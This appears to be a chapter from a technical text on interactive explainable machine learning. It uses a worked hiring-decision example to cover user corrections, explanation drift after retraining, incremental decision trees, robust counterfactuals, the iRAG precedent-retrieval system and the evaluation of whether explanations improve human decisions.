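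The final sample had 705 participants. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent and 342 told two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to four levels of support:

| Average accuracy | No support | Label only | Label and features | Features can be switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
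| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. For sparrows, the two versions with features beat no support, but the label alone was not significantly better than none. Being able to switch features added almost nothing to seeing them. When the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

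Switching had a small effect partly because about a third of the people who could do it never did. The others chose sensibly which features to switch but missed many errors. Overall, people with the option switched 33% of the wrongly detected sparrow features and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where features such as "time pressure" are a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%.

Participants who judged sparrows were right on 88% of the items where they switched something and 79% of the rest, but switching made no difference for emails. Excluding the people who never switched anything raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the label-only group. But people who use a control may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion didn't raise accuracy on emails. Their argument isn't decisive, since care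 may help more when the features are plainly visible.

People who used the switches also rated the model slightly lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. This may be a healthy reaction, since correcting a model draws attention to its errors. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) examines whether correcting the explanation, and not just the answer, makes a difference. Its researchers expected such feedback to feel less like telling the system it was wrong and more like explaining one's own reasoning.

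### When the user's rule contradicts the record

The recruiter's new rule, IF experience is more than 3 years AND the applicant passed the test THEN Hire, conflicts with 5y, whom she rejected. Either the rule or the record has to give way. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, approach this with a branch of logic that studies how to add new information to a set of beliefs while giving up as little as possible. They argue that the answer depends on the stage the system has reached:

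- During development, the user's rule takes priority, so the system changes the label of 5y to Hire.
- During evaluation by a group of users, neither side takes priority, and the system may adjust both.
- After deployment to many users, existing knowledge takes priority, and the system adopts only the part of the rule that doesn't conflict with it.

The last policy can give strange results. If the system protects 5y and accepts the rest of the rule, it will hire people with four years and reject people with five. Rago and Martinez warn of a more serious version, in which the user intends a rule for everyone but the system applies it only to one group, such as an ethnic minority.

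Their method changes a logical description of the model but leaves the model itself unchanged, so the two can increasingly disagree. They suggest measuring this disagreement and using it to decide when to retrain. One measure is each rule's fidelity on the known cases. The recruiter's new rule covers six past applicants, and the original tree labels five of them Hire, so its fidelity is 83%. The paper is purely theoretical. A skeptical-learning system would also need to rank a supervisor's rules above the user's.

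### Previewing a correction

A mistaken correction can do more damage than a mistaken label. One wrong threshold changes the suggestion for every applicant between the old value and the new one, while one wrong Reject label isn't enough to change the suggestion on the tree's Hire leaf. A correction can also have no effect while the recruiter believes it worked, and she may then take the next suggestion that matches her decision as confirmation.

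The system can catch both by running the corrected model on the past applicants before it saves the change:

| Correction | Past applicants whose suggestion changes |
|---|---|
| Mark the test as irrelevant for 9y, with one altered copy | None |
| Ignore the test column, with a two-leaf tree | 7n and 9n, from Reject to Hire |
| Lay "more than 3 years" over the Hire rule | 5y, from Reject to Hire |

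If the list is empty, the recruiter's correction may not have taken effect. To check, the system can change the test result in a range of cases and count how many suggestions still flip. When the list contains names, she can check the correction against people she remembers, but the list won't show how it affects kinds of people who have never applied.

She also needs a way to undo a correction. Removing an overlay only requires deleting the stored rule. CAIPI's copies are harder to remove because they look like ordinary records once they are in the training data. The system should tag them when it creates them, so that it can remove them later and leave these invented applicants out of the counts of past decisions that it prints beside a rule.

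## Regenerating explanations when the model or the data change

Any decision a user stores, not only a correction, can make an explanation outdated. Each one adds a training record, and Frank and BRIDGET build their explanations from the latest model and data, as Mazzoni and colleagues describe. A recruiter who asks about 9y on Monday and again on Friday may therefore get two different reasons for the same suggestion, each accurate when it was given. The risk is that she keeps relying on Monday's explanation, or that the system shows it again on Friday to save time.

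### What has to be recomputed

| What happened | What stays usable | What to recompute |
|---|---|---|
| The user labels a new case | The rule and the overview, unless the tree changes | Similar cases, counts of supporting records, track records |
| Someone relabels a past record | The record's attributes and its distance from other cases | The model, then everything built from it |
| The system retrains the model in full | The records and their final labels | Every rule, surrogate, overview and influence estimate, and the model's label for every past case |
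| The right decision changes (concept drift) | Possibly nothing | Accuracy on recent cases first, then the model and its explanations |

A new label can make a suggestion support itself. Once the recruiter accepts Hire for 9y, that case joins the training data. If she reopens the file the next day, its nearest exemplar is 9y itself, at a distance of 0, and the Hire rule has six supporting decisions instead of five. The sixth exists only because she accepted the suggestion. When the system explains a case, it should exclude that case from the evidence.

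Relabelling takes more work because Frank's tree-growing method can add records to its counts but not remove them. When a user changes past labels during a fairness check, Frank retrains the tree. It doesn't revise the track records, because *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* computes them from a separate copy of the decisions as they stood at the end of each round. The model's prediction of Hire can therefore still count as correct after the recruiter has withdrawn that decision.

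Drift is the hardest event to notice because the system doesn't record it. If the company changes its policy overnight, the tree and its rules stay the same, and every explanation still passes its fidelity check. The only sign is that the recruiter starts to disagree with the model more often.

### The hiring tree after three more rejections

Suppose the recruiter accepts Hire for 9y. Over the next week she rejects 11y, 13y and 14y, and keeps her label each time the system challenges it. The system then refits the tree on all 16 records, with at most three questions on any path:

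```
More than 5 years of experience?
├── no:  Reject  (5 records)
└── yes: Passed the test?
         ├── no:  Reject  (2 records)
         └── yes: More than 10 years of experience?
                  ├── no:  Hire    (5 records)
                  └── yes: Reject  (4 records, one of them a past Hire)
```

For 9y, the parts of the display that a busy person looks at first haven't changed:

| Explanation of 9y | Before | After |
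|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Hire | Hire |
| Smoothed confidence | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Records on the leaf | 5 Hires | 5 Hires |
| Rule | More than 5 years and a pass | More than 5 and up to 10 years, and a pass |
| Nearest counter-exemplar | 5y | 11y |
| Role of 12y | Exemplar | Counter-exemplar, although she hired this person |

The leaf still has five Hires, but 12y has left it and 9y has joined, so only four decisions about other people now support the suggestion.

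The nearest counter-exemplar used to suggest that nine years of experience was enough and five was too few. It now suggests that nine is acceptable but eleven is too many. A recruiter who remembers the old contrast will expect the model to favour the most experienced applicants, but it now rejects them.

A system that only checked whether its stored counter-exemplar was still valid would miss this, because the tree still labels 5y Reject even though 5y is no longer the nearest counter-exemplar. The distances have also changed, because the gap between the least and most experienced applicants has grown from 11 years to 13. That moves 5y from 0.18 to 0.15, although neither 5y nor 9y has changed, and puts 11y at 0.08. The system therefore has to run the whole search again.

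The stored rule holds up less well. "IF experience is more than 5 years AND the applicant passed the test THEN Hire" still covers 9y and gives it the right label. But the rule now covers nine past applicants, and the new tree labels only five of them Hire, so its fidelity has dropped from 100% to 56%.

The old Hire decision for 12y now contradicts the model, and only the recruiter can say whether it was a mistake. CINCER wouldn't show the recruiter this conflict, because it shows past decisions only when they support the model against a new label. A system that refits its tree can easily list the past decisions that the new tree disagrees with, and 12y is the only one here.

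The new tree was also a close call. Among the 11 applicants with more than 5 years of experience, splitting on the test result and splitting on whether they have more than 12 years separate the labels equally well. If the algorithm had split on experience first, the tree would recommend hiring everyone with 6 to 12 years who passed, including 11y, whom the recruiter has just rejected. Each tree gets 15 of the 16 records right. The new tree is wrong about 12y and the alternative is wrong about 11y, and an arbitrary tie-break decides which tree the recruiter sees as the explanation.

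### Trees that grow one record at a time

Refitting a tree on 16 records takes almost no time. Incremental trees were designed for a different problem, learning from millions of records a day without storing them. Domingos and Hulten introduced the Hoeffding tree in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*. It reads each record once, adds it to a set of counts and discards it. A system that explains its suggestions with past cases has to keep the records anyway, so a Hoeffding tree would give it the speed but wouldn't save memory.

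The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every case the most common label. Before splitting the leaf, the algorithm must determine whether the question that scores best on the records so far would still score best on many more. A question's score is its information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the label. With two labels, the gain ranges from 0 to 1. On the original twelve records, the experience question has a gain of 0.476 and the test question has a gain of 0.344.

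The Hoeffding bound, a result from statistics, gives a margin of error for an average of n observations, whatever distribution they come from. With two labels it is:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

where δ is the probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. The tree splits once the lead of the best attribute over the second-best exceeds the margin. Turning the formula round gives the number of records this takes:

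n = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2 × lead²)

If δ is one in ten million, ln(1/δ) is 16.12. The lead is 0.1328 before rounding, so if the gains stay the same as records arrive, the tree needs 16.12 ÷ (2 × 0.1328²), or about 457 records, before its first split.

Frank uses a variant from *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (Manapragada, Webb and Salehi, 2018), designed to learn sooner. It compares the best question with not splitting at all, which has a gain of 0. The best question's lead is then its full gain of 0.4764, so the tree needs 16.12 ÷ (2 × 0.4764²), or about 36 records. At forty files a day, the recruiter would see her first rule on day one instead of day twelve.

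The drawback is that the early rule is provisional. As records pass through the tree, the algorithm rechecks the questions it has already placed. It replaces a question if another attribute now beats the current one by more than the margin, and removes it if not splitting has become the better option. In both cases it discards everything below that point. A Hoeffding tree never revises a split, so its explanations are steadier but keep any early mistake. Manapragada and colleagues prove that their tree converges on the one that unlimited data would produce, provided the data doesn't drift. On 12 large datasets, it was more accurate than the Hoeffding tree on most and slightly less accurate on three, all of them physics simulations. It rarely took more than twice as long.

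With twelve records, the margin is 0.82, which is larger than the gain from either question, so both kinds of incremental tree would still be a single leaf that labels everyone Reject, with no rule to show. The hiring tree in the examples comes from an ordinary refit instead. Frank's designers trained the tree on a few hundred records before the user's first decision so that it would not start empty.

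Anyone who builds this tree has two settings to choose, the interval between checks and δ. The tree needn't check for a split at every record. In their experiments, Manapragada and colleagues checked leaves every 200 records and existing questions every 2,000. At those intervals, the first split in the hiring example would come at record 200 instead of 36 (and at 600 instead of 457 for the Hoeffding tree), and a wrong first question could stay for 2,000 applicants. Those intervals suit a stream of millions of records but not a recruitment office, which can check after every decision. Raising δ to one in a thousand cuts the 457 records to 196 and the 36 to 16, but causes more false starts.

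The Hoeffding tree would wait forever to choose between two equally good attributes, such as the test and the 12-year question among the experienced applicants. So Domingos and Hulten let the designer set a threshold below which the tree stops waiting and splits on whichever attribute is ahead.

The system should count the decisions that support a rule from its stored records, not from the counts inside the tree. Both algorithms start a new leaf's counts at zero because they don't pass down the records that caused the split. Right after the first split, the tree's counts would therefore show almost no supporting decisions for a rule that is based on dozens.

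Neither tree is built for drift. After 1,000 decisions under one policy, the first 100 under a new policy make up only 9% of the counts at the top of the tree. Manapragada and colleagues found that their tree copes with some drift because it can replace an outdated question, but it has no mechanism for discarding old records. They describe two older designs that are designed to adapt. One drops records outside a moving window, and the other grows a substitute branch when recent errors rise and swaps it in once it performs better. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) uses ensembles of incremental trees, which would leave Frank without the single readable path that its rules come from.

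### How much did the explanations change?

Domingos and Hulten measure the difference between two trees by the share of cases that the trees label differently and by the share that follow different paths, even if they end at the same label. They needed both measures for a proof about accuracy, but the distinction also suits explanations well, because a case's path is its local decision rule.

Replacing the old hiring tree with the new one changes the label for four of the 16 applicants (25%) and the path for nine (56%). Five of those nine, from 6y to 10y, are still labelled Hire, but their path now includes an extra condition, a change that a monitoring tool tracking only labels would miss.

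Mazzoni and colleagues suggest a quicker check, comparing the number of leaves at two points in time. The hiring tree has gone from three leaves to four, so the count detects this change, but it would miss others. The alternative tree that lost the tie-break also has four leaves, yet the two trees give different results for 11y and 12y. Running both versions of a tree on the stored cases takes little longer and shows who is affected.

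### Explaining the difference between two versions

The simplest approach is to show the recruiter both rules and let her compare them. This works for two short rules but gets tedious with trees of 30 leaves. REASONX can do some of the comparing. State and colleagues split an income dataset in half, trained a tree on each half to imitate a model before and after retraining, and asked for counterfactual rules that hold under both trees. They got two such rules and found that some rules from the first tree no longer held in full under the second.

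In the hiring example, that method gives a reassuring but incomplete answer. Both of the old counterfactual rules for 9y (5 years or less, and a failed test) still lead to Reject. But there is now a third way to be rejected, and a list of the old rules that still hold can't include it.

Another family of methods compares how much each attribute matters. *Delta-Audit* (2025) subtracts the old model's attribution scores from the new model's, on the argument that inspecting one model at a time leaves the update itself unexplained. A crude version for 9y is to count how many other amounts of experience, from 1 to 14 years, would turn Hire into Reject. The count was 5 of 13 under the old tree and is 9 of 13 under the new one, while failing the test flips the label under both. The recruiter would learn that experience now matters more, but she would probably think the model had shifted towards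 favouring more experience, when it had shifted in the opposite direction.

A sentence can show which way a suggestion changed. *VERBA* (2025) uses a language model to describe where two models' predictions differ. For a small decision tree, a template is safer because the system can work out the difference exactly, as in "Passed the test, more than 10 years: Hire before, Reject now."

Another option is to show examples. In research on robots and game-playing agents, people watch clips in which an old and a new policy behave most differently, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines whether such clips help users judge if an update is an improvement. For the recruiter, the equivalent is a list of the past applicants on whom the two trees disagree, 11y to 14y. Three of them are recent applicants she rejected herself, which leaves 12y for her to think about.

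All these methods describe what changed but not why. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough* (2026) raises this problem for language models and argues that the shift between two versions should itself be explained, using the same inputs and settings for both. In a small tree, the cause is easy to find by deleting recent records one at a time and refitting the tree. Without either 13y or 14y, the tree still stops hiring at 10 years, but without 11y the limit moves to 12. This shows the recruiter that although all three rejections pointed the same way, her decision about 11y set the limit. If she doubts that decision, she should review it before the rule becomes established.

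Today's surrogate rule may differ from last month's because the model changed, because the explainer drew different random neighbours, or both. A builder who has kept the old model can check by running the explainer several times on each version and reporting a change only if the rules differ more between versions than between runs on the same version.

### Counterfactuals that stop working

A counterfactual needs to hold only briefly if a recruiter is using it to check a suggestion, but it has to hold for longer if somebody acts on it. Suppose the company rejects an applicant with ten years of experience who failed the test, and tells her that a pass would have changed the result. She studies, retakes the test a year later and passes. By then she has eleven years of experience, and the new tree rejects her, although the old one would have classified her as a Hire.

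Researchers call such advice recourse, and many have tried to keep it valid after retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found that the published success rates can't be compared, because each method's designers chose their own kind of model change to test against. They tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on the same eight kinds of change, using four datasets and 1,000 altered neural networks for each. They measured the share of initially valid counterfactuals that still got the intended label after the change.

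The kind of change made an enormous difference. Small random shifts in a network's parameters altered under 1% of its predictions, while training again on a resampled dataset altered nearly 5%, and so did starting from a different random seed. Some methods guarantee that their counterfactuals survive parameter shifts, which is the change that does least. On data about breast tumours, the figures for three methods were:

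| Method | Small parameter shifts | New random seed |
|---|---|---|
| APΔS, with a guarantee for parameter shifts | 94% | 11% |
| Wachter, a standard method with no protection | 96% | 50% |
| RobX, which tests the area around the counterfactual | at least 99.4% | at least 99.4% |

The guarantee wasn't false. It simply didn't cover what happens when an organisation retrains its model.

RobX makes small random changes to a proposed counterfactual, runs the current model on the altered copies, and takes the average probability of the wanted label minus its standard deviation. If the score is too low, it moves the proposal towards a real training case that scores high enough. For example, the original tree rejects an applicant with five years and a pass. The nearest Hire has six years. Varying that figure by up to two years either way gives five versions. The tree hires three of them, so the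 score is 0.6 − 0.49 = 0.11. A proposal of eight years scores 1, because the tree hires everyone from six to ten. This advice is safer but harder to follow, because it asks for three more years instead of one. Kostrzewa and Zięba found the same trade-off on every dataset, where the most robust method always proposed the largest changes.

But a proposal of twelve years also scores 1 under the original tree, and the refitted tree rejects it. Testing the neighbourhood protects against small shifts in the decision boundary, but not against the recruiter starting to reject a group she used to hire. None of the eight changes in the benchmark imitates that, since their new data came from the same source as the old and their label errors were random. The 99.4% is therefore good evidence about routine retraining but little evidence about a change of policy.

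Another approach is to look for counterfactuals on which several good models agree. *ElliCE* (2026) does this for the whole range of models that fit the data almost equally well. The two hiring trees that tied are a small example of such a range. They disagree about 11y, so 11y is an unreliable counter-exemplar for 9y, but both reject 13y and 5y. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the designer set the minimum average probability that a group of models must assign to the wanted label. With smoothed probabilities from the two trees, the averages for Reject are 0.44 for 11y, 0.71 for 13y and 0.86 for 5y. A minimum of 0.5 rules out 11y, and a minimum of 0.8 leaves only 5y, which would hide the new upper limit from the recruiter. I would be wary of a high minimum in a tool meant for checking suggestions, because the recent and uncertain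 part of the model most needs checking.

When drift never stops, no single counterfactual will last. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, propose to maintain counterfactuals instead. Their system keeps a list of issued counterfactuals and goes through it after every ten new records:

1. If the model now gives the original case the wanted label, the system retires the counterfactual, because nobody needs it any more.
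2. If the counterfactual has lost the wanted label, or the model gives that label a probability below 0.6, the system repairs it.
3. Otherwise it mostly leaves the counterfactual alone. One version also nudges it towards recent real cases from time to time.

A repair moves the counterfactual a small step, either in a direction that raises the probability of the wanted label or towards recent cases that have that label, while pulling it back towards the original case. On three artificial data streams with gradual drift, counterfactuals quickly became invalid without repairs, including those from RobX. With repairs, about 99% were valid at the end when the push towards the wanted label was twice as strong as the pull back, and 79–85% when the two were equally strong.

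Repairing an explanation in small steps suits gradual drift, but a sudden policy change may move the decision boundary too far for this to work. A repair also doesn't help someone who has already acted on the earlier advice. The applicant who retook the test needed to hear about the new limit before she started studying. Otherwise, the company has to honour what it told her.

### iRAG, a language model that cites past decisions

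A system can also avoid retraining. *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) presents iRAG, in which a language model with fixed parameters retrieves similar past decisions and bases its suggestion on them. The collection starts empty and gains one record with each decision. When its suggestion differs from the user's judgment, iRAG shows her the precedents it retrieved.

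Much of the design comes from BRIDGET, which switches between a phase in which the human decides and one in which the machine does. Mazzoni and colleagues proposed that BRIDGET should judge the model by a fading accuracy score, which gives recent decisions more weight, but they didn't test it. Mazzoni and Failla did. Their version is:

fading accuracy = sum of (weight × 1 if the model matched the final decision, else 0) ÷ sum of weights

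The latest comparison has a weight of 1, and each earlier one has λ times the weight of the one after it, where λ is at most 1. Suppose the model was wrong once and then right twice. If λ is 1, its score is 2/3, or 0.67. If λ is 0.5, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the score is 1.5 ÷ 1.75 = 0.86.

The score moves iRAG between three states:

| State | What iRAG does | When it leaves |
|---|---|---|
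| Silent observer | Makes predictions but doesn't show them | To contestator, above 0.70 after about 30 comparisons |
| Skeptical contestator | Shows its answer and precedents when it disagrees | To surrogate above 0.80, back to observer below 0.55 |
| Deferring surrogate | Decides by itself and asks the user when it lacks evidence | Back to observer, if errors that the user reports push the score below 0.55 |

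The user can also hand over control or take it back. While iRAG acts as the surrogate, the score can only fall, because only decisions the user flags as wrong count towards it. If she stops checking, the score stays the same however badly the system performs. Mazzoni and Failla therefore call for periodic reviews.

Fading also applies to the precedents. iRAG ranks them by

similarity × λ^(number of records added since)

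with a separate λ. In the experiments λ was 0.99861, which halves a precedent's score after about 500 further decisions. Suppose a new applicant has eleven years and a pass. The Hire for 12y has a similarity of 0.95 but is 500 decisions old, so it scores 0.47. Yesterday's Reject for 13y has a similarity of 0.85 and keeps nearly all of it. Without fading, iRAG would rank the old Hire first. To keep recent but irrelevant cases out, it considers only precedents with a similarity of at least 0.7 before fading, and it passes the top five to the language model.

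Mazzoni and Failla tested this on 2,000 invented customer-support tickets spread over four quarters. In each quarter after the first, either 10% or 40% of the tickets nearly duplicated earlier ones whose correct answer had since changed. Simulated staff handled them: a chief executive who was always right, an expert in one topic, and an intern who gave last quarter's answer to changed questions. Fading the precedents had these effects on the error rate, in percentage points:

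| Error rate on | 10% of later tickets changed | 40% of later tickets changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tickets | down 7.9 to 8.9 | down 2.6 to 3.8 |
| Stable tickets | up 2.3 to 2.6 | up 1.3 to 1.9 |
| All tickets | up 1.5 to 1.8 | up 0.1 to 0.2, within the margin of error |

Discounting precedents by age helps when the right answer has changed and hurts when an old precedent is still right. In the 40% condition, the two effects would cancel out if about a third of all tickets had changed. The actual share was 30%, because none changed in the first quarter. Few recruitment policies change that fast. If someone can identify the precedents that a known change affects, a builder would do better to discount only those than to discount everything by age.

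Fading the accuracy score mainly increased the share of tickets the model decided, by 5 to 8 percentage points. In the 40% condition, the overall error rate also rose by about 0.9 points. iRAG's error rate in that condition was 9.5–10.5%, compared with 14.0% for a simpler system that always let the model decide unless it lacked evidence. In the 10% condition, iRAG did no better than the simpler system.

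These results depend on very cooperative users. The simulated staff accepted a suggestion whenever a second call to the language model judged it correct, so they were unlikely to accept a wrong answer. However, this check passed 23% of the model's answers that exactly reproduced a known wrong one, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher. The simulation also relied on a chief executive who was always right, someone few organisations have. The chief executive decided at least 800 of the 2,000 tickets (the whole first quarter and the first 100 of each later quarter) and was assigned the hard tickets among the rest.

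One advantage of the precedents as explanations is that the recruiter can open and read them. But they go out of date faster than a tree's rules. Each new decision changes the ranking, so the same question can bring up different precedents a week later even if the language model hasn't changed. Recording only the model's version won't be enough to reconstruct what she saw.

### Keeping a record and announcing changes

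Storing only the decisions and regenerating explanations on request would produce a false history for 9y. The current tree justifies Hire by contrast with 11y, whom the recruiter hadn't yet rejected when she accepted the suggestion. An auditor would conclude that she had weighed an upper limit that didn't exist at the time.

The following procedure avoids this and tells the recruiter when the reasons change:

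1. Give every version of the model a number, and log which training records and labels it used. For iRAG, log the state of the collection and the fading settings as well.
2. With each explanation, store the version number, the case's values at the time, u, m, y, the confidence, and any random seed.
3. Keep the explanation exactly as it appeared on the screen, including which parts the recruiter opened. Never overwrite it with a newer one.
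4. After each update, run the old and new versions on the stored cases. List the cases whose label changed, the cases whose rule or nearest counter-exemplar changed, and the past decisions that the new version contradicts.
5. When a suggestion relies on a reason that has changed since the recruiter last saw it, announce the change beside the suggestion, even if the label is the same.
6. Ask about contradicted decisions such as 12y separately, and keep the original final label whatever she answers.

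For the next applicant with nine years and a pass, the announcement could read, "The suggestion is still to hire, but the rule now also requires no more than 10 years of experience. The closest rejected applicant now has 11 years of experience, whereas the previous one had 5." The decision-maker can then decide whether she meant to set an upper limit when she turned down three people in a week.

If the system announced every difference, she would soon learn to ignore the messages. It can log a sixth supporting record, or a change in confidence from 0.86 to 0.88, without notifying her. It should notify her of a new condition, a reversed contrast or a changed label. Because 9y's file is closed, a message about it would only interrupt her. The same message is more useful beside a similar applicant, when she is about to rely on the old reason.

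## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

A recruiter who has read the rule for 9y, compared similar applicants and learned what changed since last week may still make a worse decision than she would have made alone. The share of suggestions she accepts is the easiest figure for a skeptical-learning system to log, but it doesn't measure whether her decisions are better or worse. She may accept more suggestions because the explanations help her notice her own mistakes, or because they make the model's mistakes look reasonable.

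### How acceptance can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose the system challenges a recruiter on 100 applicants. With only two labels, a challenge means that exactly one of u and m is right. Here the recruiter is right about 60 applicants and the model about 40. She handles one such set with bare suggestions and a comparable set with explanations:

| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and explanation |
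|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 12 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| All suggestions accepted | 32% | 58% |
| Final decisions correct | 68% | 58% |

If she had never challenged a suggestion, she would have been right 60% of the time. She did better than that with unexplained suggestions and slightly worse with explained ones, although she accepted nearly twice as many of the explained ones. The explanations led her to accept 8 more right suggestions but also 18 more wrong ones. Accepting more suggestions improves her decisions only if more than half of the extra ones are right.

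Overall accuracy can hide this. If the 100 challenges arose among 1,000 applicants and the other 900 decisions stayed the same, ten extra errors would lower overall accuracy by a single percentage point. A test should therefore report accuracy on challenged cases separately, along with several other measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Share of cases in which y is correct | Whether the suggestion or the explanation made the difference |
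| Acceptance of right suggestions | Share of challenges with a correct m in which the user switches to m | Whether she would accept anything |
| Acceptance of wrong suggestions | Share of challenges with a wrong m in which she switches to m | Whether she refuses everything |
| Consistency | Share of repeated files that get the same y both times | Whether y is correct |
| Time | Seconds between the challenge and the final decision | Whether she spent them reading |
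| Understanding | Share of new cases for which she can predict m | Whether she can tell when m is wrong |

A test of consistency needs to show the recruiter the same files more than once, because agreement with past decisions rises almost automatically in skeptical learning. Whenever she accepts a suggestion, her decisions move closer to the pattern the model has learned from her.

The table deliberately omits ratings of trust and confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that they aren't enough without objective performance and a measure of how well people recover from errors. In the skin-lesion survey, for example, participants became more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

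The first three measures also need a correct answer that comes from neither the user nor the model. In hiring, this could come from a written policy detailed enough to decide each application, or from a panel that never saw the model's suggestion.

### Frank's simulated users

Frank's designers tested it on three public datasets. They treated Adult as a set of credit decisions, COMPAS as predictions of reoffending and HR as decisions about promotion. For each dataset, a simulated user labelled 2,000 records with Frank's help, and the designers averaged the results of ten runs. There were five kinds of user:

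- The real expert always gives the label recorded in the dataset.
- The absent-minded expert gives that label 75% of the time.
- The coin-tosser picks a label at random.
- The Bayesian expert is a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each attribute separately.
- The similarity expert is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar records.

In most of the experiments, the users followed a fixed policy of accepting every suggestion, refusing every one or choosing at random. The results in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making* show how much the value of accepting depends on who accepts. These are the final accuracies of the first three users when they refused every suggestion and when they accepted every one:

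| User | Adult: refuse | Adult: accept | COMPAS: refuse | COMPAS: accept | HR: refuse | HR: accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real expert | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Absent-minded expert | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Accepting every suggestion raises the coin-tosser's accuracy on Adult by 21 percentage points and lowers the real expert's on COMPAS by 25. The expert's accuracy stays below 1.00 even when the expert refuses, because Frank's other checks still change some labels. Frank's designers point out that the recorded labels in Adult and COMPAS are themselves biased, so departing from them isn't always a mistake.

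The high scores on HR are less impressive than they look, because only 8% of the records in that dataset have the favourable label. A system that promoted nobody would score about 0.92, more than any user in the table. On Adult, where 25% of the records have the favourable label, giving every record the unfavourable label would score 0.75. A test on unbalanced data should report accuracy for each label separately.

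Explanations came into only one of the experiments, with the Bayesian and similarity experts. These are the users who judged five invented exemplars and five invented counter-exemplars, and accepted m if they agreed with the model on more than half. The designers compared this with the same users accepting at random. The last column gives the gap in favourable decisions, which is the share of men who received the favourable label minus the share of women:

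| Dataset and user | Suggestions accepted | Final accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, Bayesian | 52% → 94% | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| Adult, similarity | 50% → 38% | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| COMPAS, Bayesian | 50% → 94% | 0.60 → 0.53 | −0.08 → −0.01 |
| COMPAS, similarity | 50% → 74% | 0.62 → 0.59 | −0.05 → −0.02 |

On HR, Frank never challenged the Bayesian expert. It challenged the similarity expert only 14 times in the explanation condition, and that expert refused every time.

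The designers take the higher acceptance as confirmation that Frank's explanations satisfy these users, and they note the exception on the Adult dataset. They also say that reducing the gap between men and women lowered accuracy, a claim the numbers support better than the one about satisfaction.

The 50% starting point comes from a coin toss that the designers programmed. It isn't how often these users would accept a suggestion without an explanation, so the rise to 94% can't measure the effect of adding one.

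The acceptance rule also makes it easy to accept the model's suggestion. If such a user replaced the recruiter for 9y, u would be Reject and m would be Hire. If the user's classifier rejects all ten invented applicants, it agrees with the model on the five counter-exemplars, which is exactly half, so the user keeps Reject. If the classifier hires just one exemplar and rejects the other nine applicants, it agrees with the model on six, so the user accepts Hire for 9y even though the classifier disagrees with the model on the other four exemplars. A stricter rule would count only the exemplars, or check whether the user's classifier changes its prediction for 9y.

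Frank's tree also trained on some of the same records as the two simulated experts before the experiment began, so they were more likely to agree with each other from the start.

Accepting Frank's suggestions seems to have led it to make more of them. The share of Adult records on which Frank challenged the Bayesian expert rose from 3.5% to 11.2%. In a run of 2,000 records, that means about 220 challenges instead of about 70, and over 200 accepted suggestions instead of roughly 36. A plausible reason is that the model trains on every suggestion the user accepts, so it gradually learns from its own output and drifts away from the user. A trial that measures only the acceptance rate would not detect the increase in challenges.

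The smaller gap between men and women is also ambiguous. The coin-tosser's decisions have almost no gap, because a coin toss doesn't depend on gender. On COMPAS, where half the records have each label, the Bayesian expert's accuracy is 0.53, barely better than a coin's. Its decisions may have become fairer mainly by becoming less informative.

Frank's designers didn't test local decision rules or the overview in this way, and no people took part in their experiments or in iRAG's.

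### The Trento trial as a test

The trial on students' phones did involve people, but the system gave no reasons for its challenges. The abstract by Bontempelli and colleagues mentions potential benefits such as less effort and better data, but the comparison with a variant that never challenged anyone showed no improvement. This difference comes largely from what the researchers measured.

The favourable evidence comes from the fourth week. Each evening, the app listed the places where the model thought the student had been, about 30 predictions a day, and asked the student to mark the wrong ones. On average, students left 76% unmarked. This figure can overstate the model's accuracy, because if a student skims the list and marks nothing, every prediction counts as correct. The researchers acknowledge that some students may have marked only some of the mistakes. Home was also by far the most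 common answer students gave, so a model could get many predictions right by guessing it. Students ignored more than half of the lists.

The unfavourable comparison also has weaknesses. Every student in the trial received challenges, and the variant without them was a second model, so the comparison can't show how students would have labelled their days without being challenged. The number of students sending sensor data also fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last, and those who disliked the challenges may have been quicker to leave.

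The researchers chose to ask about location partly because GPS coordinates could show, independently of the students and the models, whether a student was at home or at the university. But their published comparison of the two models relies on the students' own labels.

### People who decide before they see the suggestion

In skeptical learning, the user always commits to u before seeing m. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, used the same order with 283 people recruited online. Participants read a table of facts about a university student, such as grades and tuition debt, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Each participant did this for 15 students, and the AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of them.

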